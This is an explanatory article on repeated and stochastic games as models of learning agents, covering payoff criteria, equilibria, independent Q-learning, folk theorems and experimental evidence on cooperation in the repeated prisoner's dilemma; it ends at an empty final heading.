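# Repeated games and stochastic games as models of learning agents

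## One-shot, repeated and stochastic games, and two ways to add up payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome also depends on what the others do. In a repeated game, the same players face one such situation again and again and remember at least some of what happened before. A stochastic game, or Markov game, adds a state of the world that the players' actions can change, so a choice made now affects which situation they face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Economists have since applied the two models to pricing and fisheries, biologists to cooperation between animals, and computer scientists to programs that learn by trial and error alongside other learning programs. Computer scientists call a player an "agent", a strategy a "policy" and a payoff a "reward", and authors use the two sets of terms interchangeably.

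### A game played once

A normal-form game consists of a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. All players choose simultaneously, without seeing the others' choices. A player may choose a single action or randomize over actions with probabilities they choose. Each player then receives a payoff, and the game ends.

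The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for the column player. Two players who follow this reasoning both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

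A player can reason about this table but cannot learn from playing it once. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines learning as a process that uses data from past play to improve a strategy. In a one-shot game, the player has no such data before the only round and no choices left after it. When researchers talk of programs that "learn the one-shot prisoner's dilemma", they mean that the program plays the game thousands of times as separate episodes. Its action in one episode cannot depend on what the opponent did in an earlier one, except through whatever the training has changed. A game is repeated in the technical sense when the players' strategies may use the record of earlier rounds, so these episodes are not a repeated game, although they look like one to an outside observer.

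### Repeated games

In a repeated game the players meet the same normal-form game, now the stage game, in rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number of rounds may be finite or infinite. Write aₜ for the combination of actions that the players take in round t. If everyone sees everything, the history at the start of round t is the list

hₜ = (a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

which is empty before the first round. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. "Always defect" is a strategy that ignores the history altogether. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous action, looks at one entry of it.

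There are many other strategies. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a strategy for just three rounds must specify one of two actions after each of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories. Even without randomising, that makes 2²¹, or about two million, strategies.

Players do not always see everything. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, separates three cases by what the players observe after each round:

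- Under perfect monitoring every player sees all the actions. Two petrol stations that post their prices on the roadside are an example.
- Under imperfect public monitoring all players see the same noisy signal, whose probabilities depend on the actions. Two producers may see only the market price, which falls when one of them floods the market and also when demand happens to be weak.
- Under private monitoring each player sees a signal of their own, such as their own sales.

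The differences matter when players want to punish one another. With perfect monitoring, everyone sees a defection, so punishment never falls on the wrong player. With a noisy public signal, players who follow any rule of punishing after bad signals will sometimes punish a partner who did nothing wrong, but both players know that the signal has appeared. With private signals, they no longer share that knowledge, so each player has to guess what the other has seen to know whether to punish or expect punishment.

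### Stochastic games

Many situations do not stay the same from one meeting to the next. Fish stocks run down, and firms go bankrupt. A stochastic game handles this with five components:

- a finite set of players, 1 to n;
- a set S of states, with a probability for each of being the starting state;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the present state is s and the players take the combination of actions a;
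- a payoff function Rᵢ(s, a) for each player i.

At the start of each round, all players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. Each player receives their payoff for that state and combination of actions, and the next state is drawn at random according to the transition function. This repeats forever or until the game reaches a terminal state. In some definitions the payoff also depends on the next state, but replacing it with its expected value leaves the expected totals unchanged. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and actions, which is why the game is called a Markov game.

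Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging task as their running example. Several robots move about a grid and collect items, some of which are too heavy for one robot. The state records the position of every robot and item, and whether each item is still there. When two robots lift an item together, the state changes to show that it is gone, and play continues with the remaining items. Each state is in effect its own normal-form game, and the robots' actions determine which game comes next.

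The other models are special cases of stochastic games. A stochastic game with only one state is a repeated game, because the payoff table is the same in every round. If there is only one player, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, the state changes and the agent receives a reward.

Much of the work on stochastic games concerns stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state and not on how play reached it. A repeated game has only one state, so a stationary strategy plays the same action, or the same random mixture of actions, in every round. As Garrido-Merchán points out, if players are limited to such strategies, the only equilibria of a repeated game are those that repeat an equilibrium of the stage game forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection in every round. Any cooperation in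 equilibrium requires strategies that depend on earlier rounds.

Every repeated game with perfect monitoring can be written exactly as a stochastic game. The state in round t is the history hₜ, the transition appends the latest actions, and the payoffs are those of the stage game. A strategy that uses the whole history then becomes stationary. Garrido-Merchán calls this translation a tautology and adds that it yields no algorithm, because the number of states grows exponentially. The prisoner's dilemma has 4ᵗ histories of length t, which is 1,048,576 after ten rounds and more than a trillion after twenty. A learner needs to revisit a state to find out whether another action would have done better there, but no history recurs within a single run of play.

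Workable methods therefore keep only part of the history. A memory-one strategy, which looks at what both players did in the previous round, has four cases to handle after the opening move. How much useful information this loses depends on the opponent. Against tit-for-tat, a player's own last action determines the opponent's next one, so the rest of the history isn't needed to predict it.

### Adding up the payoffs

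Play produces a stream of payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂, … for each player, or a stream of expected payoffs where chance plays a part. To say that one strategy is better than another, one has to turn the stream into a single number. For a game of T rounds the obvious choice is the sum

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁, with t = T.

Over infinitely many rounds that sum usually has no finite value. A player who earns 1 per round and a player who earns 3 per round both have an infinite total. There are two standard repairs. The normalised discounted payoff is

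(1−γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 (economists mostly write δ). The average payoff is

lim inf, as T → ∞, of (1/T) · (the sum of the first T payoffs).

Multiplying the discounted sum by 1−γ puts it on the scale of a single round. If both players always cooperate, the discounted sum is 3/(1−γ), which is 30 at γ = 0.9 and 300 at γ = 0.99. The normalised sum is 3 in both cases. For a fixed γ, this scaling does not change which strategy is best.

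γ can be read as patience, where each round of delay multiplies a payoff's weight by γ. It can also be read as the probability that play continues after each round. If the game ends with probability 1−γ after each round, round t takes place with probability γᵗ, so the expected plain total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted sum. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover whose battery fails with probability 0.05 after each step, so γ = 0.95. On this reading, a game with γ < 1 eventually ends with probability 1, but it still counts as infinitely repeated because the players never know that a given round is the last. Players who do know which round is last may behave differently as it approaches.

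The expected length of such a game is 1/(1−γ) rounds, often called the effective horizon. This is 10 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. It is a rough guide, since at γ = 0.9 about 35% of the total weight still falls on rounds after the tenth.

Albrecht and colleagues argue that the discount factor γ is part of the problem's definition, not a setting to adjust until a program trains well. In their example, a rover with γ = 0.5 does best by driving straight down a steep slope, where it has an even chance of being wrecked. With a high enough γ, the best policy would be to take the long way round, because changing γ changes the problem being solved.

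Two invented payoff streams show how much the choice of measure can matter. Stream A gives 10 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Stream B gives nothing for ten rounds and 2 in every later round. Their normalised discounted payoffs are 10(1−γ) + γ for A and 2γ¹⁰ for B.

| Measure | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over 20 rounds | 29 | 20 |
| Sum over 100 rounds | 109 | 180 |
| Normalised discounted payoff, γ = 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
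| Normalised discounted payoff, γ = 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.81 |
| Average payoff | 1 | 2 |

B's average payoff is twice as high. With discounting, B ranks higher only when γ is above about 0.961, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 26 rounds. Without discounting, the total payoffs are equal after 29 rounds.

The average payoff does not depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time. Raising the first payoff of stream A from 10 to a million would leave its average at 1. A learner that plays badly for its first million rounds and perfectly afterwards therefore has the same average payoff as one that plays perfectly from the start, as long as the early mistakes do no lasting damage. With discounting, those early mistakes lower the learner's payoff, so how long it takes to learn matters.

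The definition uses the "lim inf" because a running average need not converge. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) constructs a stream of zeros and ones in blocks whose lengths are the factorials: one 0, two 1s, six 0s, 24 1s, 120 0s, 720 1s and so on. The average is 0.79 after 33 rounds, 0.17 after 153 and 0.85 after 873. Each new block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, and the swings keep widening towards 0 and 1. The lim inf is the lowest value that the average keeps coming arbitrarily close to, here 0. It is the cautious choice because a player gets credit only for what the average eventually stays above, give or take any small margin.

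Bishop and colleagues produce such streams even with a single player, a single state and two actions that pay 1 and 0, by having the player switch actions on a timetable. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, write the average-payoff objective with an ordinary limit. That limit exists for the stationary policies they have in mind when there are finitely many states, but it may not exist when players can condition on the whole history.

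How do the two measures relate when γ is close to 1? For any bounded stream there is a chain of inequalities, which Bishop and colleagues take as their starting point:

lowest limit of the averages ≤ lowest limit of the discounted payoffs ≤ highest limit of the discounted payoffs ≤ highest limit of the averages,

where the discounted payoffs are normalised and their limits are those as γ goes to 1. If the averages converge, the two ends of the chain coincide and squeeze the middle. So for one fixed bounded stream with a long-run average, the normalised discounted payoff tends to that same average as γ goes to 1. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) contains the same result for streams of utility across generations. In the example above, 10(1−γ) + γ tends to 1 and 2γ¹⁰ tends to 2, as they should. The converse holds too: if the discounted payoffs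 of a bounded stream converge, so do the averages.

When neither measure converges to a limit, the two can remain different even as γ approaches 1. Bishop and colleagues give a second stream, which pays 0 from round k! up to round 2·k! for every k and pays 1 otherwise. Its running average repeatedly falls back towards 1/2, but its discounted payoff never falls below about 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

All this concerns a fixed stream, but a player who optimises will in general choose a different stream for each γ. Even so, in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best discounted payoff that a player can guarantee and the best long-run average converge to a common limit if the states and actions are finite in number. *Tauberian theorem for value functions* (2016) takes this theorem as background and extends it to games in continuous time. In some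 games, most famously the Big Match, the two criteria require different strategies even though the values agree.

### Equilibrium

Once each player has a number to maximise, one can ask which strategies fit together. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing alone. In symbols, with Uᵢ for player i's payoff, π for the equilibrium strategies and π₋ᵢ for those of everyone but i:

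Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every player i and every alternative strategy πᵢ′.

Here Uᵢ may be the payoff of a single round, a discounted payoff or an average, and whether given strategies form an equilibrium can depend on this choice and on γ. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a single Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium of the repeated version, because cooperating with an opponent who always defects lowers a player's payoff by 1 each round. The repeated game has many other equilibria, since by the folk theorem almost every payoff above a guaranteed minimum is an equilibrium payoff when players are patient.

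In games that unfold over time, Nash equilibrium has the weakness of allowing empty threats. For example, a shop might announce that it will sell at a loss for ever if a rival opens next door. If the rival believes this and stays away, the shop never has to sell at a loss. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing strategy alone. But the threat is empty, because if the rival did open, the shop would do better to share the market than to keep selling at a loss.

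Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would never arise if everybody followed their strategy. Garrido-Merchán identifies this requirement with Bellman's principle of optimality, which is used in problems with one decision-maker. A plan can be the best one from the starting point and still prescribe poor actions in situations it never leads to, but Bellman's principle and subgame perfection both require sensible actions in those situations too.

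In a stochastic game, the corresponding idea for stationary strategies is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response from every state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Shapley proved one exists for two-player zero-sum games and that Arlington Fink later extended the result to any number of players and any payoffs. Both results are for discounted payoffs, and they leave open how players who do not already know an equilibrium would reach one.

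### Strategies, learning rules and the moving target

Tit-for-tat reacts to its opponent, but it does not learn. After ten thousand rounds it is still the rule it was in the first, and somebody who knows the rule can predict what it will do after any history. A learning rule works one level up, by replacing one strategy with another. Albrecht and colleagues write it as a function L that takes the data collected so far, Dₖ, and the current strategies, πₖ, and returns new ones:

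πₖ₊₁ = L(Dₖ, πₖ).

The strategies that L produces may be very simple. Many learning programs for stochastic games only ever use stationary strategies, and the past affects their play only through the learning rule.

Whether a rule counts as a learning rule or a strategy depends partly on where the game begins and ends. The rule "play whichever action has earned more per round so far" is a learning rule if training consists of separate episodes, because it adjusts a strategy between them. If the same two players meet in one unbroken repeated game, the rule is itself a strategy, because it assigns an action to every history. An opponent who knows the rule can work out a best response to it and influence the actions it produces.

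The simplest way to build a learner for a game is to forget that it is a game. An independent learner applies a method for a single agent and treats the other players as part of the scenery. Independent Q-learning is the usual example. Player i keeps a table of estimates Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), each meant to be the discounted sum of payoffs that follows from taking action aᵢ in state s and acting well afterwards. After each round the learner moves one entry a small step α towards what has just happened:

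Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α · [rᵢ + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, ·) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)].

The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. The formula reflects the other players' actions only through the payoff rᵢ and the next state s′.

As long as the others stick to fixed stationary strategies, this is entirely sound. From player i's side, the probability of moving from s to s′ after action aᵢ is

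Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) · Pr(a₋ᵢ | s),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do and Pr is the probability that their strategies give to it. Averaging over the others' actions in this way turns the game into an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is a best response to them. But the formula contains the others' strategies. When they learn, Pr changes, Tᵢ changes with it, and the estimates in the table describe a world that has gone. Garrido-Merchán notes that every run in which several agents learn at once violates the assumption of fixed opponents, and with it goes the guarantee that Q-learning converges.

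The stag hunt, a two-player game in the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, illustrates the problem. Hunting stag pays 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Hunting hare pays 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if the partner also hunts hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, stag is worth 4q on average and hare is worth 2 + q, so stag is better only when q is above 2/3. Two learners who start by choosing at random each face q = 1/2, find that hare earns 2.5 and stag earns 2, and shift towards hare. Each learner's shift lowers the q that the other faces, which makes stag even less attractive. At q = 0.2, hare earns 2.2 and stag earns 0.8. Both learners end up hunting hare for 2 each when they could have had 4 each by hunting stag, even though each correctly estimated what it faced at the time.

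A single agent learning alone faces a milder form of this problem, since the term max Qᵢ(s′, ·) is itself an estimate that shifts during learning. But its environment stays fixed, so the estimates can become accurate. With several learners, the target changes because all of them are learning. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the known convergence results cover restricted classes of games and mostly hold only for particular algorithms. Two results they cite, for learners that adjust their strategies in small steps in the direction that increases their payoff, apply only to normal-form games with two players and two actions each.

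Independent learners can still succeed in practice without a guarantee. Albrecht and colleagues ran two of them on a foraging task in an 11-by-11 grid, with one item that either robot could lift and one that needed both. The pair found the optimal joint plan, which takes 13 steps. They improved faster than a central learner controlling both robots, because each had six actions to explore in each state, while the central learner had 36 combinations. In that task, however, cooperation was in both robots' interest. For the prisoner's dilemma, Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed an idealised version of independent Q-learning in 2010, with infinitely small learning steps. They found that two such learners can behave chaotically and never settle on the equilibrium, yet receive a higher average payoff than they would at the equilibrium.

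## The repeated prisoner's dilemma between patient players

When two players play the prisoner's dilemma only once, both defect and get 1 each. If they play repeatedly, each can make its cooperation in the next round depend on what the other does in this one, which makes it possible for both to cooperate and get 3 a round. How patient they must be for this to work depends on how they punish a defection. It also matters whether they know when the game will end.

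### A known last round

Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. Nothing they do in the tenth can have later consequences, so they defect, as they would in a one-shot game, whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they defect there too, because their choice cannot change what happens in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, shows that mutual defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it applies equally if there are ten million rounds.

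Requiring only Nash equilibrium still rules out cooperation in the finitely repeated game. If a Nash equilibrium included cooperation, there would be a last round in which either player might cooperate, after which both would defect and get 1 per round. A player who was going to cooperate in that last round could gain immediately by defecting instead. The other player could not effectively retaliate, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round.

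The argument requires a round that the players know would be the last. Such a round can exist even when the length of the game is uncertain. If the players know only that the game cannot exceed 100 rounds, they can still reason backward from round 100. But if the game continues after every round with the same probability γ, no round is known in advance to be the last, and players in round 50 expect as many further rounds as they did in round 1.

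Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Repeated Games*, warn that backward induction can be criticized on both empirical and theoretical grounds. One theoretical weakness is that each player must be certain that the other reasons the same way. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, remove this assumption. Suppose each player believes there is a small chance ε that the other mechanically follows grim trigger. With n rounds left, a player who defects gets at most 5 + (n−1). A player who follows grim trigger gets 3n if the other is the mechanical type and at least n−1 otherwise. Cooperating is better when ε(2n+1) ≥ 5. For ε = 0.01, this holds when at least 250 rounds remain, so two ordinary players can cooperate for at least the first 9,750 rounds of a 10,000-round game.

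### Grim trigger

Now let the game continue with probability γ after each round, and let both players use grim trigger. Each gets 3 per round, a discounted sum of 3/(1−γ). A player who defects gets 5 in that round. The other then defects for ever, and the best reply is to defect too, for 1 per round. Cooperation is a best response when

3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ), that is, when γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

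| γ | Keep cooperating | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.667 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

A player who defects gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. At γ = 1/2 the expected number of later rounds is one, so the gain and the expected loss cancel.

The rule needs a small change to make the pair of strategies subgame perfect. As usually worded, it has a player defect forever once the *other* player has defected. A player who has just defected would then have to cooperate in the next round against an opponent who is certain to defect, and would get 0 instead of the 1 from defecting. If a defection by either player makes both defect forever, the pair of strategies is subgame perfect for every γ of at least 1/2.

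When γ is below 1/2, the players cannot sustain mutual cooperation, since no punishment is harsher than permanent defection. They can still do better than 1 each by taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects, and reverting to permanent defection if anyone breaks the pattern. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth 5γ/(1−γ²), while refusing is worth 1/(1−γ). Taking turns is worthwhile when γ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P) = 1/4, so at γ = 0.4, for example, it is an equilibrium even though steady cooperation is not.

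### Tit-for-tat

A player using tit-for-tat punishes a single defection for a single round, which is a weaker deterrent. Consider defecting once and then going back to cooperation. The payoffs in the two rounds are 5 and 0 where they would have been 3 and 3. The deviator gains 2 now and loses 3 a round later, which is a good bargain whenever 2 > 3γ. Alternating between defection and cooperation repeats the bargain every two rounds and earns 5/(1−γ²). Comparing that with 3/(1−γ) gives the condition for cooperation,

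γ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S) = 2/3.

At γ = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.8125, constant cooperation 7.5 and constant defection 6.5. At γ = 0.8, alternating is worth 13.889, constant cooperation 15 and constant defection 9. For γ between 1/2 and 2/3, grim trigger supports cooperation but tit-for-tat does not.

This compares only a few plans, and some cleverer one might beat them all. Garrido-Merchán rules that out by treating tit-for-tat as a fixed part of the environment. Since tit-for-tat only copies the player's last action, this leaves a decision problem with two states, C and D, named after the opponent's next action. Their values satisfy

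V(C) = max{3 + γV(C), 5 + γV(D)},
V(D) = max{0 + γV(C), 1 + γV(D)}.

At γ = 0.6 the solution is V(C) = 7.8125 and V(D) = 4.6875. Defecting is best in state C, because cooperating gives only 3 + 0.6 × 7.8125 = 7.6875. Cooperating is best in state D, because defecting gives only 1 + 0.6 × 4.6875 = 3.8125. The best response is therefore to alternate, and no other strategy does better, however long its memory. Solving the same equations for other values of γ gives constant defection below 1/4, alternation between 1/4 and 2/3, and constant cooperation above 2/3.

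The method works against any opponent that is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. A player facing an opponent with k states has a decision problem with k states, which a single-agent method such as Q-learning can solve if the opponent is not learning too.

Tit-for-tat also has the defect that, with these payoffs, two players using it are never in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they take turns defecting for ever. The player due to retaliate could break the cycle by cooperating instead. Retaliating is worth 5/(1−γ²) and forgiving is worth 3/(1−γ), so forgiving is better for any γ above 2/3. But tit-for-tat deters defection in the first place only if γ is at least 2/3, so 2/3 is the only value that could satisfy both conditions. Even at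 that value, tit-for-tat fails after a round of mutual defection, because it prescribes defection for ever, worth 3, when cooperating once would start a cycle worth 6.

### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides steady cooperation. A family of results called folk theorems describes the range of these outcomes. The theorems get their name because the original result was common knowledge among game theorists in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Rasmusen (1992) observes that most of the work in stating that a repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes is defining "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium".

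In every equilibrium, the payoffs must be feasible, meaning they are weighted averages of entries in the stage-game table. Each player must also get at least their minmax value, since a player who plays a best reply in each round can always secure that much. In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax value is 1, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply to that earns 1.

These limits can be drawn on a graph with the row player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the column player's on the vertical. The feasible payoffs fill a kite with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). Cutting off everything below 1 for either player leaves a smaller kite with corners at (3, 3), (4⅓, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 4⅓), which has two thirds of the area. Payoffs near the corner at (4⅓, 1) are very lopsided. The players reach that corner if the column player always cooperates and the row player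 defects in two rounds out of three. If the row player defects slightly less often, a sufficiently patient column player will accept the arrangement, because the alternative is to get 1 in every round from then on.

The discounted versions differ in how much of such a region they cover and in whether the threats are credible.

- The original version concerns Nash equilibrium. Any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax value are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium if γ is close enough to 1. The players follow an agreed path, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax value for ever.
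- James Friedman's version of 1971 yields subgame-perfect equilibria, but only for payoffs that give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. The players punish by reverting to that equilibrium for ever, which is credible because nobody gains by departing from it alone.
- Fudenberg and Maskin's version of 1986 covers all the payoffs of the original with subgame-perfect equilibria. It requires either that there be only two players or that the set of attainable payoffs have as many dimensions as there are players.

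In the prisoner's dilemma, the stage-game equilibrium gives each player exactly the minmax value, so Friedman's simple threat can sustain every outcome in the smaller kite. In other games, it cannot sustain some outcomes. When two firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, for example, it cannot sustain outcomes in which one firm earns less than in the stage-game equilibrium, even if that firm still earns well above its minmax value.

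In all three versions, the players can base their actions on a public random draw, such as a coin toss that everyone sees, which lets them achieve any weighted average of payoffs exactly. Without such a draw, they can approximate the average by rotating through the outcomes in the right proportions.

The 1986 version is hard to prove because punishing an opponent can lower the punisher's own payoff. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a player who holds the opponent to 0 must accept −2 per round. The punisher will refuse unless refusing leads to something worse, and whoever has to carry out that second punishment needs a still stronger threat. With discounting, the threats eventually can't be made strong enough, because lengthening a punishment adds only rounds so distant that they hardly count.

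For two players, the solution is to punish both. After any deviation, each player minmaxes the other for N rounds, and then they return to the agreed path. If anyone deviates during the punishment, the N rounds start again. Both players carry out the punishment because completing it returns them to the agreed path. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is N rounds of mutual defection, and deviating from the agreed path is not worthwhile when 2 ≤ 2(γ + γ² + … + γᴺ).

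| Rounds of mutual defection | Lowest γ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.544 |
| 5 | 0.509 |
| for ever | 0.5 |

Five rounds of punishment deter almost as well as an endless one, and they leave the players a way back to cooperation.

With three or more players, there may be no combination of actions that minmaxes everyone at once, so Fudenberg and Maskin reward the punishers instead. If player j deviates from the agreed path, the others hold j to the minmax value for long enough to wipe out the gain. Play then moves permanently to a new path on which each of the others gets a small bonus and j does not. A punisher who fails to carry out the punishment becomes the next target and loses the bonus in every later round. When γ is close enough to 1, even a small permanent bonus outweighs the finite loss from punishing.

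The dimension condition makes these bonuses possible by letting the players reward the punishers without rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin show what goes wrong without it, using a three-player game. Each player picks one of two actions, and all get 1 if the three choices match and 0 if they don't. The minmax value is 0, because two players who choose differently ensure that the third gets nothing. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium with γ < 1 gives any player less than 1/4. In every round, two of the players must each choose the same action with probability at least 1/2, so the third can choose it too and match them with probability at least 1/4. If a is the lowest equilibrium payoff, the third player can get at least (1−γ)/4 from the current round and γa from later rounds. Hence a ≥ (1−γ)/4 + γa, so a ≥ 1/4.

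### When only the long-run average counts

The folk theorem is simpler for players who care only about their average payoff per round. It yields subgame-perfect equilibria without any dimension condition, and it includes payoffs on the boundary, where a player gets exactly the minmax value. Aumann and Shapley (1994) proved this version in *Long-Term Competition*, which dates back to the 1970s, and Ariel Rubinstein proved it independently.

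The proof is easier because a deviation of finite length does not raise a player's long-run average. Defecting once against a cooperator earns 2 extra points, which add 2/T to the average over T rounds, and this gain vanishes as T grows. For the same reason, a punishment of finite length does not lower the punisher's long-run average, even if it lasts a thousand rounds and takes more points from the punisher than from the offender, so players need no reward for carrying it out. A player could profit only by deviating infinitely often, but then the punishments would also recur and pull the average down.

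Tit-for-tat is still flawed when players judge outcomes by their average payoff. After a single mistake, two tit-for-tat players average 2.5 each forever, and either could raise that to 3 by forgiving a defection.

For two players, the folk theorem gives the same equilibrium payoffs under the average as under discounting with γ very close to 1, apart from payoffs on the boundary. This equivalence can fail with three players. In the three-player matching game, 0 for everyone is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff under the average, but under discounting the lowest such payoff stays at 1/4 however patient the players become.

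### People in the laboratory

In experiments, a random draw after each round decides whether the same pair plays another, and γ is the probability that they do, which everybody knows. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this design in 1978 and found that γ had only a modest effect on cooperation: 19% of subjects cooperated in the first round at γ = 0.105 and 36% at γ = 0.895. Their subjects faced a programmed opponent, played one repeated game per treatment and did not earn money in proportion to their points.

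*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reported much more favourable results. In the experiment, 390 students played several repeated games for money, with a new partner in each game. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether play continued, which it did with probability γ = 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the die games. Excluding the first three games, when subjects were still learning, cooperation averaged 9% at γ = 0, 27% at γ = 1/2 and 38% at γ = 3/4.

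The fixed-length games show that length alone does not explain this. With four expected rounds and an uncertain end, 46% cooperated in the first round, compared with 35% when there were exactly four rounds. In the known last round, cooperation fell to 11%, about the same as in a game played once. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round of a fixed-length game, so it fits the end of the game well and the beginning poorly.

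Dal Bó also compared two payoff tables at γ = 1/2. In the first, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.54, slightly above γ, so mutual cooperation can't be sustained in equilibrium, though taking turns cooperating can. In the second, the threshold is 0.45, so mutual cooperation can be sustained. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first table and 19% under the second. Outcomes in which exactly one player cooperated were not significantly more common under the first table, where taking turns is an equilibrium.

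In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested whether practice leads people to cooperate wherever they can. They had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 throughout, with R at 32, 40 or 48. The last column of the table gives first-round cooperation over all the games. The column before it gives the minimum probability that the other player is using grim trigger, rather than always defecting, that a player must believe in for grim trigger to be the better choice.

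| γ | R | Mutual cooperation an equilibrium? | Belief needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | no | none suffices | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | yes | 0.72 | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | yes | 0.38 | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | yes | 0.81 | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | yes | 0.27 | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | yes | 0.16 | 85% |

As subjects gained experience, cooperation fell from 29% in the earliest games to under 6% in late ones when it was not an equilibrium. When it was an equilibrium, the average rate rose with experience, but only from 39% to 50%, and in some treatments it fell.

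The column of beliefs explains much of the difference. With this report's payoffs and γ = 0.6, grim trigger earns 7.5 against itself and 1.5 against constant defection, while constant defection earns 6.5 and 2.5. Grim trigger is therefore better only if the chance of meeting it is above 50%, but at γ = 0.75 any chance above 20% is enough. The choice resembles the stag hunt, where trying for the better outcome risks the worst one. Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant if grim trigger is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to use either strategy, which for these payoffs requires γ ≥ 0.6.

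In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. Two thirds of the choices come from papers that at least one of them co-wrote, but they report the same main results from other people's data. By the fifteenth repeated game, 53% of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 17% did where it could not. When the treatments are divided by risk dominance instead, the figures are 63% where cooperation is risk dominant and 20% where it is not.

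Neither test comes close to determining the outcome. Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium for all fourteen payoff combinations that researchers had tried at γ = 3/4, yet first-round cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 0 to 76%. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was worthwhile even for someone with little confidence in the other player. The pooled data also explain Roth and Murnighan's weak results in 1978. For payoffs like theirs, the survey's estimates imply that raising γ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a subject's first repeated game and 61 points in the fifteenth.

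Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most of people's behaviour in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers have estimated or elicited strategies. People seem willing to use tit-for-tat even though it is not subgame perfect.

### Too many equilibria

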